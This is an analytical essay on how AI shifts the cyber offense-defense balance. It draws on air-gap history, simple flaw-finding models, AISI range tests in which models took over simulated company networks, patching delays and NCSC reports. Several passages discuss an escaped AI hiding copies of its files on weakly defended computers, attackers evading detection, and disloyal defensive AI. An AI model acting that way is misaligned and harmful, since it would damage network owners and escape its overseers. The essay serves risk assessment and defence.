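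In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen draws on the NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 to list ways spies defeated security without solving any hard mathematical problem. They tampered with computers in the post, used USB drives to get malicious software into isolated networks, tapped cables between data centres, and obtained keys through legal orders. Branwen concludes that the difficulty of the mathematics is "often among the least of the factors" in a system's security.

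Air gaps can fail. In the most famous breach, around 2009, the Stuxnet program reached the isolated control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and damaged roughly a thousand centrifuges. But the operation needed detailed knowledge of the plant and a way to carry the program inside, and most experts think two governments were behind it. It set back Iran's nuclear programme without ending it, and security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010.

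Weisiger's claim is about reliability, which matters more to an attacker who must get into many networks than to one who needs a single success. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of crossing each of 20 air gaps. It has an 88% chance of getting into at least one network, but only one chance in 10²⁰ of getting into all of them. Isolation therefore makes it much harder to disable a whole country at once, even though it can't guarantee the safety of any particular site. It gives less protection if the 20 networks use equipment from the same supplier, because a single act of tampering could then open them all.

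To put Branwen's point in numbers, suppose that in a given year an organisation has a one in a billion chance of losing its secrets through its cipher, a 10% chance through its software and a 5% chance through its staff, all independent. The total risk is about 14.5%, and a perfect cipher would not noticeably change it. Verifying enough of the software to reduce the software risk to 1% would bring the total down to about 6%, most of it due to the staff.

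Isolating a machine makes it less useful, and someone has to bring it new software and take away its results. Some plants send results out through a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can physically travel back. Updates still have to go in, and someone has to decide which ones are safe. If the staff let an AI system decide, the air gap protects them only as well as that system screens the updates.

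## AI attackers against defended networks: models and measurements

Most organisations cannot isolate their networks or replace all their software with verified programs, so they have to fix flaws before intruders use them and catch the intruders who get in anyway. AI can help both attackers and defenders, so its effect depends on which side it helps more.

### When both sides search harder

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used contest success functions like Tullock's to model how ground invasions and attacks on flawed software change when attacker and defender both invest more. In both models, extra investment on both sides favours the attacker when investments are small and the defender when they are large.

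When both armies are small, the defender has to leave gaps along the border, and each unit the attacker adds is another chance to get through. Once both armies are large enough, the defender can cover the whole border, and adding more attackers achieves little.

A simplified example shows the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defender searches first and fixes a share d of them, and the attacker independently finds a share a of the original 100. On average, the number of flaws the attacker can use is

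100a(1 − d)

If the two sides are equally good at searching, this gives the following results.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

The program is fairly safe when each side finds 10% of its flaws, because the attacker misses most of them, and much safer at 99%, because the defender has fixed nearly all of them. AI that raises both sides from 10% to 50% makes the program less safe, but further progress of the same kind would eventually make it safer than it was at the start.

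The good final result depends on the defender keeping up with the attacker. If the attacker finds 99% of the flaws and the defender only 90%, about ten in every hundred remain usable, ten times as many as when both find 99%. A small lag matters more as the tools improve, because going from 90% to 99% cuts the share of flaws the defender misses from 10% to 1%.

The example assumes that every fix reaches every computer at once, that the two sides' discoveries are independent, and that nobody adds new flaws. In practice, sides with similar tools will often find the same flaws. If both always found the easiest ones first, the attacker could use only 100(a − d) flaws, or none if the defender was at least as good. An attacker that found 99% of the flaws would still have nine to use against a defender that found 90%.

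An average of one usable flaw is not very reassuring either, since an attacker may need only one. If searches find each flaw independently with 99% probability, there is a 63% chance that at least one remains. At 99.9%, the chance is still almost 10%.

### Which advances help whom

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that computer networks favour attackers and nine that they favour defenders, and considers how progress in AI would affect each. It concludes that the subject has too many aspects for a single answer.

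Two of the arguments seem to contradict each other. One is that an attacker needs only one success, and the other is that an attacker must get through all the defences. Both can be true, because a network may have many ways in and several barriers along each. If there are n routes with m barriers each, and the attacker has an independent chance p of passing each barrier, the chance that at least one route works is

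P = 1 − (1 − pᵐ)ⁿ

If a network has 50 routes in, with three barriers on each, an attacker who passes each barrier 10% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting in. If AI raises that rate to 30%, the chance of getting in increases to 75%. The defender can reduce it to 33% by adding a fourth barrier to every route, or to 24% by closing 40 of the routes. A defender who controls the network's layout can therefore partly offset an attacker's greater skill without matching it. These measures work less well if the barriers fail together, for instance because one administrator's account can switch them all off.

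Lohn expects the effects of AI to change as it improves. Once it is reliable enough to work without supervision, attackers can run many operations at once, and small organisations can use it to monitor their networks day and night. When it matches human experts, it gives criminals skills that only governments had before, and it gives a small water company expert-level defence that it could never have hired people to provide.

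Computing power could favour defenders. An attacking agent that runs on a victim's computers may have little memory or processing power. If it relies on a larger system elsewhere, the messages between them may reveal it. Defenders can run a more capable model on their own machines. These constraints would particularly affect an escaped AI that had no data centre of its own.

Other changes may make defence harder. AI speeds up programming, so there will be more code to protect. This weakens the flaw-finding example's assumption that nobody adds new flaws. Companies are building AI into their systems even though attackers can deceive it, and their staff may forget how to run things by hand. If many organisations use the same AI to write their software or guard their networks, they may share its blind spots. Lohn notes that developers could reduce this last risk by telling the AI to vary its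 work.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI attackers on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attack and defence. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small and weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

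AISI deliberately built a weak route into that network but did not build one into its newer range, Zero Energy. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and follows many of the defensive practices that experts recommend. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had taken over the simulated network without human help.

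| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which also reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

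GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its success rate under the same conditions is unlikely to be below about 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 per run, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts.

AISI was also impressed by how the models got in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. This suggests that AI attackers can do more than repeat known methods faster.

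Small improvements add up over a long task, which may explain how models went from never succeeding to succeeding every time so soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. If one failure ends a 32-step attack, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% raises the overall chance of success from 3% to 72%. Real models can retry failed steps, so the relationship between per-step and overall success is more complicated. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

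AISI has repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress. It tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts take to do them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year instead of less than threefold, and newer models then exceeded its projections. The progress is not limited to one company, since GPT-5.5, the second model to finish one of AISI's ranges, came from a different developer than the first (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

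### What the ranges leave out

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no people or AI systems watching for and responding to intruders. The test therefore did not measure whether the models could avoid detection, stay in a network or do lasting damage while someone tried to stop them. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

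A setup error made the models' task easier by giving them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords or other login details. AISI treats the result as showing what an attacker could do after getting a foothold, and plans to separately test whether models can break in from outside.

AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so the results do not show what a criminal could do with the public version. They are more relevant to a hostile AI system or a thief who has stolen a model, since both would probably disable the safeguards.

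The results support OpenAI's decision to rate the two Astra models "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI gives a model that rating if, without human help, it can either find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. Zero Energy is evidence that the Astra models can do the latter.

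Evidence on the first is more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, tested the model on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real software and devices with no planted flaws. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
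| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, including one in a widely used database program. But neither model solved an Elite challenge, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The difficulty labels are predictions and only a rough guide, since GPT-6 Astra solved more of the Hard challenges than the Medium ones. Still, its failure on every Elite challenge suggests that the best-protected systems were beyond it. They may not be beyond GPT-6.2 Astra, which did better than its predecessor on Zero Energy, or beyond later models.

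### Tests against a live defence

When a defender is monitoring a network, each step of an attack can expose the attacker. If each step has a 5% chance of alerting someone, the attacker has a 19% chance of completing 32 steps unnoticed. In The Last Ones, AISI did not penalise models for actions that would have set off alarms, so the models had no reason to avoid them. A stealthier attack would probably have taken longer.

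Irregular's tests suggest that stealth was improving less than other skills. On a set of shorter exercises, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate in finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 85%. Its average for evading detection was 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. One reason may be that an attacker can easily tell whether it has broken into a computer but often cannot tell whether anyone has noticed. But the exercises are a small sample, and a developer could train a model specifically for stealth.

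Human attackers have faced live defenders in tests of real organisations. In 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA reported on its own hackers' attempts to break into two organisations. According to breached.company, the security team at the second organisation isolated the affected computers within 2 to 20 minutes, before the intruders could take control of them. CISA had to abandon that route and start again from a foothold it was given. The defenders caught some of its later activity, but CISA still took control of the system that managed the organisation's accounts. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* makes the more general point that quick containment can stop the first intrusion without removing the routes open to someone already inside.

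GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about sixteen times as long as that security team's slowest response. The model would therefore have had to avoid alerting such a team, because it was too slow to finish before the team responded. But the team still lost once CISA's hackers had a foothold, and the models in Zero Energy began with something like a foothold.

In a more direct comparison, Francesco Balassone and colleagues (2025), working with the security company Alias Robotics, ran 23 contests in which each of two teams used AI agents to protect its own computer and attack the other's. The defending agents fixed a flaw in 54% of cases, and the attacking agents got in 28% of the time. But some of the fixes broke the service they were meant to protect. When the researchers counted only cases in which the service kept running, the defenders' success rate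 fell to 24%, and when they also required that no attacker had got in, it fell to 15%.

Under either of these stricter measures, the two sides were near parity, and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. However, 23 contests could easily miss a real difference. The company also makes the software that ran the agents, and the models of 2025 were much weaker than those AISI tested a year later. The more lasting lesson is probably that a defender's success depends greatly on whether the protected system has to keep working.

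*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most of them used basic methods, such as logging in with exposed passwords or keys. The incidents confirm that real networks can be easy to enter, but provide little evidence of how the models would fare against well-defended ones.

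### Repairs before release

The security technologist Bruce Schneier was optimistic about defenders in *Machine Learning to Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2019). Like Buterin, he expected software companies to use AI to find flaws before releasing a program, which would leave attackers with little to find. He could imagine software flaws eventually disappearing. He expected the period before then to be dangerous, because so much older software would still be in use.

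AI has made the repairs in his argument look realistic. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the finalists' systems searched large programs without human help. They found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced fixes for 11. The average task cost about $150.

By late 2026, defenders were fixing flaws on a much larger scale. The head of the NCSC said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A British government trial, Project DROMOS, used AI to examine live government systems and found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. AISI spent two weeks using several models to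 look for mistakes in the settings of a test copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

These numbers show that defenders are finding more flaws, but we can't tell what share they have found, because nobody knows how many there are. In the example of 100 flaws, the record number of fixes is consistent with either a rise from 10% to 50%, which would mean five times as many repairs and the most dangerous point on the curve, or a rise from 50% to 99%, which would mean only about twice as many repairs but a far safer program.

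Schneier's argument also has to allow for search tools improving after a program is released. A company may check a program thoroughly before releasing it in 2026, but attackers could search it in 2028 with a much stronger model. The company can keep searching and release more fixes, but customers then have to install them.

If software becomes nearly free of flaws, attackers will look elsewhere. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that when both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will move to areas where people can still add something, including niche skills and insiders. An AI attacker could, for example, persuade or pay an employee to help.

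### Why live networks are harder to defend with AI

In September 2026 the NCSC's Dave Chismon gave a less hopeful view of the near future. He began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are technical and "all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, because the attack either works or doesn't, but a defender's AI often gets none. If nobody breaks in after a change to the network, the change may have worked, or nobody may have tried.

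Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may do the attacker almost no harm, but a bad fix can cut off every employee who works from home. Chismon wrote that some company directors would see little difference between an attack that brought down their systems and a botched defence that did the same. A person therefore has to weigh each risky action and answer for it, which slows defenders down. He concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

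The contests run by Balassone and colleagues support part of Chismon's argument, since the defending agents did much worse when they had to keep the service running. But the argument applies less to software makers, who can test a fix on a spare copy of the program, where an AI can tell whether the flaw is gone and the program still passes its tests. Schneier's optimism and Chismon's pessimism can both be reasonable, because Schneier was thinking mainly about companies that write software and Chismon about organisations that have to keep it running.

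The delay Chismon describes is partly a choice. A government that feared an immediate attack might let AI disconnect computers without human approval, and accept some disruption. That would remove the delay, but an AI with the authority to shut down a network could do great harm if it made a mistake, if an attacker deceived it, or if it was not loyal to its owners. Chismon suggests judging each automatic action by its likely reach and impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is, and whether anyone can reverse the action. By these criteria, isolating one laptop is much easier to justify than disconnecting a hospital.

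Six weeks later, the NCSC's annual report predicted that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the network and can install sensors in it, change it, and decide what normal behaviour looks like. This is compatible with Chismon's warning, because he was describing how defenders use AI now and the report was describing what they could achieve. The report also says that the advantage is not guaranteed and will take investment and discipline. The British government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, which will begin by detecting and blocking attacks.

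AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists three uses for AI in defence: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response. Chismon's objection applies most strongly to automating the response. Strengthening a system in advance requires no split-second decisions, so defenders could use AI for much of this work before trusting it to act alone.

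### Organisations that install fixes late

A fix protects only the computers on which it is installed. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry, which locked computers and demanded payment, disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Almost two months earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry used. The NCSC's 2026 report says that even hackers linked to governments often get in through flaws that organisations could already have fixed.

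The flaw-finding example assumed that every fix reached every computer at once. Suppose instead that an organisation has installed only a share u of the available fixes. The number of flaws an attacker can use against it becomes

100a(1 − ud)

The table shows the results when the attacker and the software maker are equally good at finding flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | All fixes installed | 90% installed | 50% installed |
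|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 10.8 | 50.0 |

As attackers' and defenders' tools both improve, an organisation that installs every fix eventually becomes safe, while one that installs only half of them faces growing danger. Although the latter benefits from the same research, it never reaches Garfinkel and Dafoe's second phase, in which further improvements favour the defender.

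The table may understate the risk to slow organisations, because a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers, as in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. An attacker who is poor at finding flaws can therefore still do well against a slow organisation by studying the fixes. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, its maker finds 90 of them, an attacker can find only 10% alone, and an organisation has installed half of the fixes. If the attacker learned nothing from the fixes, it could use 5.5 flaws on average. If it learned from all of them, it could use 46 on average: the 45 that the organisation has not yet fixed and one that the maker missed.

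Record numbers of fixes add to defenders' work. If r fixes arrive each day and an organisation takes T days to install each one, it has about rT known flaws open at any time. If AI makes the number of fixes ten times larger, the organisation has to install each one in a tenth of the time to keep the number of open flaws from rising. An organisation that installs fixes monthly would have to install them about every three days.

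The NCSC's response to the Zero Energy results, published the same day as *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), called on every organisation to reconsider its risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. Exposing less closes some routes into a network, which can help greatly even against a more skilful attacker. Installing fixes within hours is hard for a hospital or factory that has to test each update on equipment it cannot easily switch off. In an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI and a large proportion that do not.

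Poorly defended organisations also put others at risk. Lohn notes that small organisations make up much of a country's critical infrastructure, and that attackers can use a small supplier to reach a better-protected customer. An escaped AI could also take over computers in these organisations, even if it never got into a military network. Many of these computers would be too weak to run a large model, so controlling a million office computers would not be equivalent to controlling a large data centre. But they might be enough for an attacker that wanted to cause disruption, make money or hide copies of its files.

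To gain a decisive strategic advantage, an attacker would need to disable enough of the organisations that could resist it, and keep them disabled while they tried to recover. Exploiting only the laggards would not be enough. Lohn notes that many writers consider the effects of past cyberattacks small and reversible. None of the tests on AISI's ranges measured how quickly a victim could rebuild, which might matter more in a long conflict than how quickly the attacker got in.

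### Whether attacks have risen

For most of 2026, crime figures did not clearly reflect the skills that AI showed in tests. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI could transform attack and defence within months. By late September, software makers had released fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC still saw no matching rise in the use of software flaws when it published its annual report on 3 November.

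Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software that combines AI agents with hacking tools, much of it written to help organisations test their own defences. They often ran it on cheap open-weight models. One such program was reportedly used in the attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

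The two NCSC statements are about different things. Some criminals who would have attacked anyway may have started using AI, which would increase AI-assisted attacks more than total attacks. The NCSC gave no figures for either, but it said that AI made attackers faster, more thorough and cheaper to run, so a rise in the total would not be surprising.

The attacks were unlike what the Astra models did in Zero Energy. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that good standard security could have prevented nearly all of the incidents. Access to models partly explains this difference. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and offers the more permissive version only to approved security users, while the criminals relied on weaker models or illegally resold access. If open-weight models remain several months behind the leading ones, as they were in late 2026,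 attackers could have models of Astra's ability sometime in 2027.

The NCSC also found the AI-assisted attacks noisy and easy to detect, which fits Irregular's finding that evasion had hardly improved. It warned that this might change if the programs' developers began to prioritize stealth. An agency can count only the attacks that somebody notices, so quieter AI attackers might at first make the figures look better.
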